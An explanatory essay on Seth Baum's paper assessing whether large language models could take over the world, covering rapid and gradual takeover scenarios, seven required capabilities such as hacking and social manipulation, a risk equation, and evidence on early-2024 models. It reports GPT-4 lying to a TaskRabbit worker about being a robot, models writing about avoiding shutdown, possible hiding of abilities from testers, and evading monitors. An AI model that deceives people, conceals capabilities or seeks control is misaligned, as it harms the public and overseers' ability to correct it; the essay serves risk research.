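# Seth Baum's assessment of takeover catastrophe risk from large language models

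## What does the paper ask, and what would a takeover by language models look like?

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Seth Baum (2024) asked whether the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT could take over the world and cause a catastrophe. Baum is the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies events severe enough to threaten humanity as a whole. *Risk Analysis* published the paper online on 30 June 2024 and later in print in volume 45, number 4 (Baum, 2025).

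A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It works on tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce a paragraph or a working computer program. LLMs use deep learning, which finds patterns in data with many-layered neural networks. Developers train the network by adjusting a huge number of internal values until its predictions improve, rather than writing rules by hand. The result is so complex that even its designers do not fully understand it.

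Worry about machines taking over goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about an "ultraintelligent machine". For most of the time since then, it concerned machines that did not exist. In 2017, for example, Baum and Anthony Barrett modeled how a hypothetical superintelligence might lead to disaster. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and people could ask a commercial product about almost any subject and get fluent answers. Baum writes that, for arguably the first time, actual AI systems were raising serious concern about takeover. In a summary of the paper on its website, GCRI calls this "a historic change", partly because analysts can now compare theories of takeover with systems that exist. Baum makes this comparison using seven characteristics that a system may need for takeover.

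### The dispute of 2023

The paper arose from a public dispute. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The dangers it raised included "loss of control of our civilization," machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs.

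Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about advanced AI for some twenty years, declined to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he predicted that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result would be the death of everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, reasoning in part that nobody can calculate the critical thresholds in advance, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. The next day the subject came up at a White House press briefing. By the end of May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

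The concern in both the letter and Yudkowsky's article was GPT-4's successors, and both used GPT-4 as a limit that developers should not exceed until they knew more. Neither contains a claim that GPT-4 itself was about to seize power. Baum assesses the takeover risk from the LLMs of the time separately from the risk from later, larger ones.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency,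 accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real media, but according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms a privilege that some people do not have.

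The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected on different grounds. In *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, written in the spring of 2023, he said he was afraid of LLMs because they were too stupid. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had accused a lawyer of sexual harassment after misreading an op-ed that reported the opposite. He wrote that GPT-4 played chess about as well as a chess computer from 1978 and could not plan. He thought people were crediting it with intelligence it didn't have, then extrapolating from that to its successor. But much of the essay is aimed at opponents of the six-month pause, who feared that China would use the time to leap ahead. Marcus thought that fear rested on the same inflated picture of the next model.

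Gebru and her colleagues argued that the letter distracts from present harms, and the charge applies equally to Baum's paper. If attention is limited, an article about LLMs conquering the world uses up some of it. Baum grants that the present harms are real, including low-paid work screening harmful content, misinformation at scale, a large environmental footprint and biased output. He replies that all of these deserve attention, but that none of them requires ignoring takeover entirely. An analysis of the risk can help settle how much attention takeover should get. If the risk is low, people who want to work on other problems have a stronger case for doing so, and if it is high, policy should change.

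Why analyse something that many experts consider far-fetched? Baum appeals to an argument from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who pointed out in 2010 that a very low risk estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the experts' argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the experts' argument puts the odds of takeover at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the true odds are one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure. When the stakes are this high, the experts' view that the risk is negligible is therefore not enough to end the discussion, though this calculation does not show that takeover is likely. Baum adds that people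 and institutions may be biased against taking catastrophic risks seriously.

Baum also considers a more cynical explanation for the debate, that AI companies encourage fear of takeover because it makes their products look powerful. He finds this plausible, but notes that corporations have a long record of doing the opposite and playing down the dangers of what they sell, with tobacco the standard example.

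The reply to the distraction charge seems sound as a defence of doing the research. It is weaker as a defence of the headlines, since a magazine article predicting everyone's death competes for attention very differently from a careful paper in a risk journal. Gebru and her colleagues were also complaining about where people place responsibility, which the reply doesn't address. Talk of "powerful digital minds" can make people overlook the companies that build and deploy these systems. The strength of this complaint depends on the kind of takeover, because company decisions account for most of what happens in one of Baum's two pathways.

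### Control, and what follows from it

Baum uses the term "AI takeover catastrophe" for an event with two parts. In the first, one or more AI systems take control of the world. Outcomes for everyone then depend mainly on how those systems behave, and people can no longer decide their own fate or shut the systems down. To take control, the systems would have to commandeer human-made resources or create new ones. Baum mentions breaking into critical infrastructure, manipulating people over the internet and using robots for physical work, and he allows for methods nobody has yet imagined.

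In the second part, the systems use their control in a way that results in catastrophe, meaning a large loss of what is morally valuable. Human extinction, a large fall in population, a global collapse in living conditions or suffering on a very large scale would all count. The catastrophe can be an unintended by-product of the goal a system is built to pursue, which is often to maximise some quantity. For example, a system built to maximise economic production might automate the whole economy and leave most people to starve. Someone could also give a system a catastrophic goal on purpose, but Baum thinks this is less likely because people generally dislike catastrophes.

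Baum spends most of the paper on control, mainly because what LLMs would do with the world matters only if they could take it over. He adds that a takeover would be momentous even if it turned out well, and that the public debate is mostly about control. Lack of space also played a part.

The definition doesn't cover every disaster involving AI. If a terrorist used an LLM to help design a pathogen, the result could be a global catastrophe, but it would fall outside the paper because a human would have been in charge throughout. A finding that takeover risk is low would not mean that the risk of this kind of catastrophe is also low.

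### A single system, quickly

Earlier writers on AI takeover concentrated on two classes of scenario, and Baum adapts each to language models. In one, a rapid single-system takeover, an AI system quickly gains enormous capabilities, perhaps by rewriting its own source code or acquiring much more computing power. It uses them to defeat any attempt to restrain it or shut it down, suppresses potential rival AI systems, and ends up in sole control. If its objective does not fit human values and interests, catastrophe follows. The best-known source for this scenario is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

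The LLM version starts from a language model's basic task of selecting the token that best fits its training and the text it has received. Baum imagines an advanced LLM that tries to do this as well as possible. More computing resources would improve its calculations, so it seizes some of them and eventually all of them. It takes over the world and converts it into a giant factory for choosing tokens. Everyone dies as a side effect, perhaps along with all other life on Earth.

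A program that only outputs text has no obvious way to build a factory. Yudkowsky argued in TIME that a sufficiently intelligent system that started with only an internet connection could still get things built in the physical world, because laboratories will make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email. More generally, people use text to give instructions to each other and to computers.

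The assumption about the model's goal is probably the weaker part of the scenario. Training selects a model for predicting tokens well, but that doesn't mean the trained model pursues good prediction as an end, let alone that it would rearrange the world to get more of it. Baum notes that some researchers prefer to say that LLMs have "objectives" and reserve "goals" for things that somebody wants to bring about in the future. In those terms, the scenario also requires a model with an objective to develop a goal.

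### Many systems, slowly

In a gradual multi-system takeover, people hand over control a piece at a time because each step makes them better off. Many linked AI systems run a growing share of the economy and of critical infrastructure. At some point the whole arrangement can sustain itself without human help. Production then continues without people, who can no longer provide for themselves.

Baum takes this class of scenario from two essays by AI safety researchers. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expected trouble to come from machine learning being best at goals that are easy to measure, not from a malicious machine that catches its creators by surprise. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than safety, so a system that tries to reduce reported crime may end up suppressing complaints. If the same happens in companies, investment and legislation, powerful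 systems will steer society by optimising the wrong quantities, and human reasoning will have less and less influence over its direction.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described how a takeover could happen through businesses. Software firms start selling "management assistants" that combine language processing with planning, and managers find that the software can direct their staff. Companies that don't adopt it become less competitive, so nearly all of them do. The most automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other, until together they can operate with no outside input. Their human workers retire on generous terms. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Goods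 are plentiful and cheap, so it is hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend too much on the companies' facilities to stop them. The companies deplete farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, because their machines can operate without them.

Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate and keep up, and it ended the same way. Competitive pressure to produce drives every version, and it matters little which company or AI system takes which step, so he doubted that fixing or shutting down any particular system would be enough. The story also bears on the complaint about responsibility, because most of the takeover consists of corporations deploying automated systems.

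In Baum's LLM version, firms use language models to automate more and more work, including the management of the computer systems behind industry, infrastructure and the military. This brings profits and growth, but after a while nobody can remove the models without causing serious breakdowns and suffering. Human oversight lapses, the models behave more and more erratically, and people lose access to the resources they need to live. The erratic behaviour is something of an addition to Critch's story, in which the machines never malfunction and the companies efficiently keep doing what years of training and competition have shaped them to do.

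Baum stresses that both LLM scenarios are illustrations, not predictions, and concedes that they may seem fanciful. Other scenarios are also possible. Critch treated the speed of a takeover and the number of systems involved as separate matters, and his essay covers both fast and slow takeovers by many systems. Christiano's version can also end abruptly, if a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures among systems society can no longer do without.

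The gradual scenario needs no sudden leap in any one model's abilities. Firms were already taking its first step when Baum wrote, by working out how to use LLMs in their operations. The later steps are conjecture. They would be hard to recognise as they happened, because for a long time people really would be getting richer, and Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

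## How does the framework get from capabilities to risk?

Baum first lists the characteristics an AI system may need to take over the world and cause a catastrophe. He then gathers published evidence on how far LLMs have each characteristic, and compares this with what takeover may require. The risk is lower when LLMs fall further short. Baum suggests using the method on any AI system that raises fears of takeover, not just LLMs.

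Baum doesn't ask how close LLMs are to the usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence (advanced ability across a wide range of mental tasks) or superintelligence (ability well beyond that of humans), because a system might become capable of takeover without reaching either. Sotala (2018) had made a similar point in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. A system could have only the abilities that takeover requires and be unremarkable at everything else, so people watching for superintelligence might miss it.

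### The seven characteristics

Baum's list runs as follows.

- C1, intelligence amplification: the system can raise its own cognitive abilities, for instance by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code. If each gain makes the next one easier, the result is a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement.
- C2, strategizing: the system can plan towards distant goals in a complex environment, even against intelligent opponents. This includes knowing what it can do and what people and other AI systems can do.
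- C3, social manipulation: the system can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not, through persuasion, trade, deception, distraction or coercion. Its targets may include the people who train and supervise it.
- C4, hacking: the system can find and exploit security flaws despite human opposition. It could use this to escape its developers' restrictions, seize computing resources or learn about people it wants to manipulate.
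- C5, technology research: the system can create technologies that help it defeat people, such as weapons or surveillance tools. It would lead the work itself, perhaps with human contributors who don't realise what they are contributing to.
- C6, economic productivity: the system can earn money to buy what it needs, or automate so much of the economy that human workers become unnecessary.
- C7, dangerous goals: the system pursues goals that would lead it to take over and then to use its control catastrophically, either on purpose or as a side effect.

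Capabilities C1 to C6 come from page 94 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom calls them "superpowers". According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. Baum keeps the six headings but doesn't specify how strong each ability must be. That makes the list easier to apply to real systems, which can have a little of each ability, but how far a system falls short becomes a matter of judgment.

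Baum then maps other writers' proposals to the same list. Critch's story of automated companies begins with software that combines language and planning, which Baum maps to C2, C3 and C6. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021, cited by Baum in its 2022 edition) describes systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to show them what they would gain from power over people. Baum maps these properties to C2 through C6. A later report by Carlsmith and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues, both from 2023, emphasise AI systems that deceive their human supervisors to escape control and pursue goals people oppose, which Baum maps to C2, C3 and C7.

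Strategizing and social manipulation appear in every case, so Baum suggests that they may be especially important. He also finds it difficult to imagine a takeover by systems that can't do a good deal of strategizing. This seems right for a system that faces resistance, because it has to anticipate what people will do, and its other abilities are of limited use if it can't combine them in a plan. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay on AI milestones, similarly proposes watching for AI agents whose strategic skill in the real world exceeds that of any group of people.

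The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks because these writers read one another. Carlsmith, for example, cites both Bostrom and Christiano as earlier statements of the worry he examines. The mapping is also inexact in places. The software in Critch's story plans, but it doesn't scheme against anyone. The case that takeover requires strategizing is therefore strong where an AI system must overcome opposition, but much weaker where companies keep handing over control because it is profitable.

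### The equation

Baum combines the characteristics in what he calls a highly simplified model:

R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of takeover catastrophe from a particular AI system or set of systems. P_T is the probability that the system is able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities. P_K is the probability that takeover catastrophe follows if the system is able to take over, which depends on its goals. If there is a one in ten chance that a system is able to take over, and a one in two chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is one in twenty. (The preprint also says at one point that P_T is a function of C7. Baum evidently means P_K.)

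R is a probability. It has no term for the amount of harm, because a takeover catastrophe is extreme by definition, and it doesn't specify a time period. The multiplication doesn't assume that ability and goals are unrelated, because P_K already applies only to systems that are able to take over. But capabilities can affect goals, and an expression that makes P_K depend on C7 alone leaves out this effect. Baum notes, for example, that a system with no awareness of the outside world might never form the goal of seizing it, but such a system would probably be unable to seize it anyway.

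Baum does not specify how the six capabilities combine into P_T, saying only that the function is complex and may include other capabilities. It is complex partly because one capability can strengthen another. For example, a system good at manipulation can trick an employee into revealing a password, and profits can pay for research.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the missing function matters. Suppose each capability is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most a takeover could require. A system scores 0.3 on intelligence amplification, 0.1 on strategizing, 0.9 on social manipulation, 0.6 on hacking, 0.5 on technology research and 0.6 on economic productivity, and P_K is 0.4.

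If takeover requires all six capabilities, the weakest one limits P_T to 0.1, and R is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If strong capabilities can make up for weak ones, P_T might instead be the average of the scores, 0.5. R is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, five times as high for the same system with the same goals.

| How the capabilities combine | P_T | R | R if strategizing rises from 0.1 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
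| The weakest one is a cap | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Strong ones make up for weak ones | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The last column shows that the choice of rule also determines which improvements matter. Better strategizing triples the risk under the cap but barely changes it under the average. Other rules would widen the range of results. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of success when an attack requires all of several techniques. Multiplying the six scores in the same way gives a P_T of about 0.005 and an R of about 0.002, a hundredth of the R from the average.

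Some of the literature supports a rule in which strong capabilities can compensate for weak ones. Sotala expects that many different combinations of abilities could be equally dangerous, including some nobody has thought of. The summary in *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI system with strong research skills that builds the social skills it lacks. Baum's remark about strategizing suggests a mixed rule, in which strategizing (C2) sets a cap and the other five capabilities can compensate for each other. In the worked example, the mixed rule gives 0.04 again because strategizing has the lowest score. Any conclusion Baum draws about a system that plans badly therefore depends heavily on whether he is right that takeover requires planning.

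### Where the list fits badly

Baum warns that a system might take over without having all seven characteristics, or have all seven and still fail. Carlsmith had the same difficulty with his own threshold. He had never heard of a good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and doubted that one exists. Comparing a system with the list can therefore make takeover look more or less likely, but can't rule it out.

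A more specific problem is that Bostrom proposed C1 to C6 as requirements for rapid takeover by a single system. A lone system trying to overpower everyone would have to improve quickly (C1) and break through its restrictions (C4), so a large gap in either capability is good evidence against that pathway. It is weaker evidence against gradual takeover by multiple systems, because human engineers can keep improving the software, and a firm that wants the software to run its operations will give it the passwords. Sotala says people might voluntarily release an AI system or put it in charge for several reasons, including competitive pressure, confidence that it is safe, and desperation. He adds that a system officially limited to advising a company could end up in control in practice if its advice had never been wrong and nobody would risk their job by going against it.

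One remedy is to model the pathways separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this with flowcharts that run from a hazard to the resulting harm. In the sudden loss-of-control pathway, a single superintelligent system creates bioweapons, builds drones and drives humanity extinct. In the gradual one, many AI systems with general capabilities displace human workers until people can't afford basic necessities. Chin would address the sudden pathway mostly by acting early, halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. That is difficult in the gradual case because people want capable AI, so most safeguards have to come later, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met. Chin assigns no probabilities, but dividing Baum's equation the same way would improve it, with a separate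 P_T and different capability weights for each pathway.

C1 to C6 are also properties of the AI system, whereas its ability to take over depends partly on its surroundings. In Sotala's example, the danger from a given level of skill in biological warfare depends on the world's defences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, put these outside factors first because they think researchers don't yet adequately understand how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. They ask where people deploy a system, what resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. By these standards, a model that drafts letters becomes far more dangerous if someone puts it in charge of a power grid, even though its scores on C1 to C6 haven't changed.

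C7 raises a different difficulty, because it combines the will to take over with the harm that follows. P_K is the product of the probability that an able system takes over and the probability that catastrophe results if it does. Two systems could each have a P_T of 0.1 and a P_K of 0.4 for different reasons. The first takes over whenever it can and causes catastrophe in 40% of those takeovers. The second takes over in 40% of the cases where it can, and always causes catastrophe. R is 0.04 for both, but the chance that people lose control of the world is 10% with the first and 4% with the second. This difference is worth keeping because Baum regards even a harmless takeover as momentous. He describes C7 as a catch-all, which fits the paper's emphasis on control. Other researchers study the will to escape control as a subject of its own. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research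 Priorities* (2025), for example, calls for work on how often and why AI systems use the ability to escape control against their developers' wishes, separately from work on the ability itself.

### Why there is no number

Baum never puts numbers into his equation. He calls the model "lightly structured", meaning that it identifies the relevant characteristics and part of the mathematical relation between them, but is too incomplete and imprecise to quantify the risk. His main reason is that the theory is uncertain, since few studies have examined what takeover would require and nothing like it has ever happened. Evidence on LLMs is also limited because developers keep some details secret, much of the research is published without peer review, and tests of how a model responds to questions reveal little about its internal goals.

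Baum also keeps the descriptions of C1 to C7 short on purpose, because a detailed account of what an AI system needs in order to take over could guide someone malicious or unscrupulous. He judges that what he publishes is safe enough, because it mostly summarises earlier work, would take much more work to turn into a functioning system, and is more useful for governing AI than for building dangerous AI. The precaution is sensible, but it gives readers less information for judging whether a system is close to meeting the requirement.

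Others have estimated the risk numerically. Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe into six premises, gave each a rough probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at a chance of catastrophe of about 5% by 2070. He called the estimate highly unstable, and a year later had raised it to more than 10%.

Baum's reluctance goes back at least to *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which he wrote with Anthony Barrett. The paper presents a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how combinations of events could lead to an accident. Catastrophe is at the top, and the six conditions beneath it must all hold for it to occur. Three concern capability: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, someone builds an AI that can start the process, and attempts to contain it fail. The other three concern safety: human efforts to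 give the AI safe goals fail, the AI doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

This is already the division between P_T and P_K, again without numbers. But the older model includes much more of what people do. Barrett and Baum marked the points where review boards, safety research or confinement could interrupt the path to catastrophe, whereas the 2024 equation can include such measures only indirectly, through their effects on C1 to C7. However, the older model covers only AI that improves itself recursively, so it leaves out Critch's automated companies. Where Barrett and Baum did not know whether safety required several measures together or just one, they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?", a label that would also suit P_T.

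Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make a much more ambitious attempt to quantify risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. (This Barrett is Steve Barrett of SaferAI.) They object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only a source of risk, and not for risk itself. Their method divides a danger into scenarios and each scenario into steps. Experts estimate how likely each step is without AI, and how much that likelihood changes when a model reaches a certain score on a test. Computer simulations then combine the estimates. Risk is the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm. The result can be a probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum.

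The advantage is that other people can check the result. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast that damage will rise tenfold is easier to refute than one that it will rise "significantly". But they rely on expert judgment because data are scarce, and Baum warns that there may be no experts on some subjects, including the probability that LLMs will cause a takeover catastrophe. His caution seems justified for takeover, which has no precedents, but less so for cyberattacks, where Murray and colleagues have done most of their testing. They intend the method to cover loss of control too, but make no such claim for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Much of the gradual pathway would be a risk of this kind.

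Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, propose the kind of formula that Baum left open. They score a model on misaligned motives, on capabilities that enable harm and on its ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the three scores, so a low score on any one keeps the combined score down. They compared the combined scores of 13 LLMs with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective without a monitoring system noticing. The correlation between a model's combined score and its average failure rate was 0.84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, which supports Baum's decision to separate capability from the other conditions for catastrophe. The test favours the score, however, because Huang and colleagues built each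 case around a motive, a capability and a form of evasion that the score already measures. A high combined score predicts misbehaviour in simulations of that kind, which falls far short of the ability to take over the world.

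## What did Baum conclude and recommend?

Baum concluded that the LLMs available in early 2024 fell far short of what takeover may require. They showed some of each of the six capabilities, so he thought concern about takeover was reasonable on the surface, but he found large gaps when he looked more closely. His evidence came from work published between 2022 and early 2024, much of it on GPT-4 and its predecessors.

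### What the models could do

On intelligence amplification (C1), researchers had already shown that models could improve themselves a little. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, had a large Google model answer each training question 32 times, reasoning step by step. They kept the reasoning that led to the most common answer and trained the model on it. The model's score on grade-school maths problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, although the researchers had not given it the correct answers. The method works because an answer the model reaches repeatedly is more likely to be correct.

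Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, had models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions to remove the failures, and trained the models on the rest. With 100 attempts at each test puzzle, the largest model they trained went from solving 7.5% of the puzzles to 20.6%. It reached 38.2% when trained on puzzles written by Codex, a stronger OpenAI model, but only 21.5% when Codex's wrong solutions were left in. Using a stronger model to write the puzzles and removing wrong solutions therefore both made a large difference. Haluptzok and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the second brought only a modest gain for the resources it took, so the process did not behave like a runaway feedback loop.

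Baum took these studies as proof that some self-improvement was possible, but only in narrow domains. Progress at the frontier still came from industrial research and enormous spending on computing power. He would have been much more concerned if LLMs had been doing most of that research.

The most important weakness was strategizing (C2). Baum cites a 2023 study by Bubeck and colleagues in which GPT-4 had to write sentences that still make sense with their words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". Even with the hint to use a noun, a verb and a noun, it wrote "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". An LLM writes from beginning to end, so it has to choose the first word with the last one in mind. Bubeck and colleagues attributed the failure to limited planning.

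Tests with toy blocks also found that large language models planned poorly. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 and similar models for the steps needed to stack coloured blocks in a given order, and only about 3% of the plans worked. A follow-up under the same title (2023) found that GPT-4 solved about 34% of problems with no more than five blocks, and about 12% on average across all the kinds of problem tested. When the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with misleading words or random strings, GPT-4's success rate on the block problems fell below 5%. Ordinary planning software solves the disguised problems as well as the originals.

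Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, concluded from this work that LLMs retrieve approximate answers from what they have absorbed and don't plan at all. He joked that people could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem. That joke is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best specialised planner on a much harder set.

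Some LLMs had also produced text about avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, which theorists have long expected from a system seeking power. Baum was cautious about this evidence. A model can write such things because they resemble its training data, even if it has neither aim.

LLMs looked more capable of social manipulation (C3), which made it more worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the best-known incident. During a safety test, GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it was a person with a vision impairment.

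People helped GPT-4 more in the TaskRabbit incident than most retellings suggest. According to the log in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the prompt told the model to hire a human and supplied a false name. A researcher operated the web browser for it and, when it got stuck, wrote in the idea of going back to the same worker. Nobody suggested the lie, though. Before telling it, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. By the time it gave the worker five stars and a 10% tip, the CAPTCHA had expired. Baum calls the incident anecdotal, which seems fair. GPT-4 lied convincingly, but people had largely laid out the plan, and in the same round of tests it was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

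For more systematic evidence, Baum cites *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), which had language models play a murder mystery game. One player secretly kills the others, and the survivors discuss each killing and vote to banish a suspect. In paired comparisons, the players banished the less advanced model in 51% of games on average and the more advanced one in 36%. Baum takes this as a sign that deception improves with capability. The trend was inconsistent, since GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures. Discussion also helped the innocent players more than the killer. When an older model, GPT-3 Curie, played every part, the players caught the killer in 33% of games without discussion and 55% with it. Baum adds that a game is far simpler than real social life, and that LLMs tended to invent facts or miss the point. For example, ChatGPT gave advice suitable for a small business when asked how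 to manage the creation of a new universe.

For hacking (C4) and technology research (C5), LLMs mainly lacked autonomy. People were using them to probe computer systems for weaknesses, repair hardware bugs and write phishing messages. OpenAI's outside experts found that GPT-4 could explain some security flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them. In chemistry, one of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a purchasing tool, and used them together to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI noted that the same procedure might find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

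In all these cases a human chose the goal and ran the project. To take over, a system acting against people would have to break into computers or develop weapons for its own purposes. Baum also noted that the best scientific LLMs were specialised models, which would be worse at the other things takeover requires. Even these models were unreliable. Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it produced false science.

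Economic productivity (C6) was the other promising area. Studies had found that LLMs made workers more productive, especially less skilled ones, and Baum thought a model might earn some income that could help with a takeover. He doubted that systems so prone to error could automate a whole economy. He also pointed to the "tenuous business models" of LLMs, whose developers were losing a lot of money. This last point seems weaker than the rest, because a developer can lose money while its customers profit, and in the gradual pathway it is mostly customers who hand over control.

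### A low probability, but not zero

Baum judged that P_T, the probability of being able to take over, was low, perhaps very low, for the models of the time. In his summary for GCRI, he wrote that they fell particularly short in intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking and technology research.

Baum gave several reasons for not putting the probability at zero. One was that the models might have undiscovered capabilities. He thought this unlikely after so much public attention, but the testing had limits. The evaluators who tried to get GPT-4 to copy itself had no access to the final version and could not give it extra training for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that using the final version or adding that training might have changed the result.

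It was also unclear what takeover requires. In particular, a system might be able to take over without much strategizing, the ability that the evidence most strongly suggested the models lacked.

The models might also have been hiding their abilities so that people would believe they were safe. Baum conceded that this is hard to rule out, but noted that one could in theory say the same of any AI system. Hiding an ability from many testers, consistently and for a long time, would also take a lot of planning. Poor results on planning tests are therefore some evidence against such deception, unless the model is faking those results too.

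### Would a capable model have dangerous goals?

Baum did not reach a similar conclusion about dangerous goals (C7). The pessimistic case starts from the token factory described earlier, since an LLM does not need people in order to choose tokens. Earlier research had concluded that hypothetical AI systems similar to LLMs, including "oracles" that only answer questions, were likely to have dangerous goals unless their designers took great care.

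LLMs might have harmless goals if they only find statistical patterns in text without understanding the world the text describes. Baum drew little comfort from this because such a model would probably be unable to take over the world anyway. If a model did understand the world well enough to take over, this reason for expecting harmless goals would no longer apply.

The first half of this reply is convincing, because ignorance adds no safety if it protects people only from systems that were never a threat. The second half is weaker. Understanding the world makes dangerous goals possible, but whether a model has them depends on how its developers trained it, and Baum had no direct evidence on that. The argument also applies better to a system that seizes control than to one that is given it. Software that managers put in charge of a factory could leave people without food even if it had no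 idea of conquest. Baum's low estimate of the overall risk therefore came almost entirely from the models' lack of ability.

### Larger models

He was much less sure about future LLMs. Developers had made models more capable mainly by increasing training data, computing power and model size, and each of these might reach a limit. According to one 2022 projection, high-quality text would run out by 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. LLMs could write new training text, but Baum saw a risk that models trained on it would drift away from human language and become worse at persuasion, or drift away from human values and become more dangerous.

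Spending on computing power had been growing exponentially. If that continued, within a few years or decades it would exceed what large companies, or even large governments, could afford. Investors might stop investing sooner if LLMs kept losing money. Much of the world's chip manufacturing was in Taiwan, where a political crisis could interrupt it, and new data centres were difficult to build. But better chips and algorithms could keep raising capabilities on a fixed budget.

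A dispute over deep learning underlay these practical questions. According to the scaling hypothesis, deep learning systems become highly capable if they are large enough and have enough data and computing power. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a scaled-up LLM could reach human-level performance on most tasks. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and others thought that scaling would not be enough and that AI needed new methods. In a 2021 study that Baum cites, Carla Zoe Cremer questioned AI researchers and found them divided over whether deep learning could lead to machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They disagreed mainly about whether deep learning can handle every type of intelligence.

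Larger models had also shown abilities that nobody expected. Researchers disagreed about whether these abilities appeared suddenly or only seemed to because of how people measured them. For example, a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make steady improvement look like a jump. This disagreement hardly mattered for Baum's purposes, because either way developers could not predict how a larger model would affect society. He was most concerned by reports that the unexpected abilities included deception.

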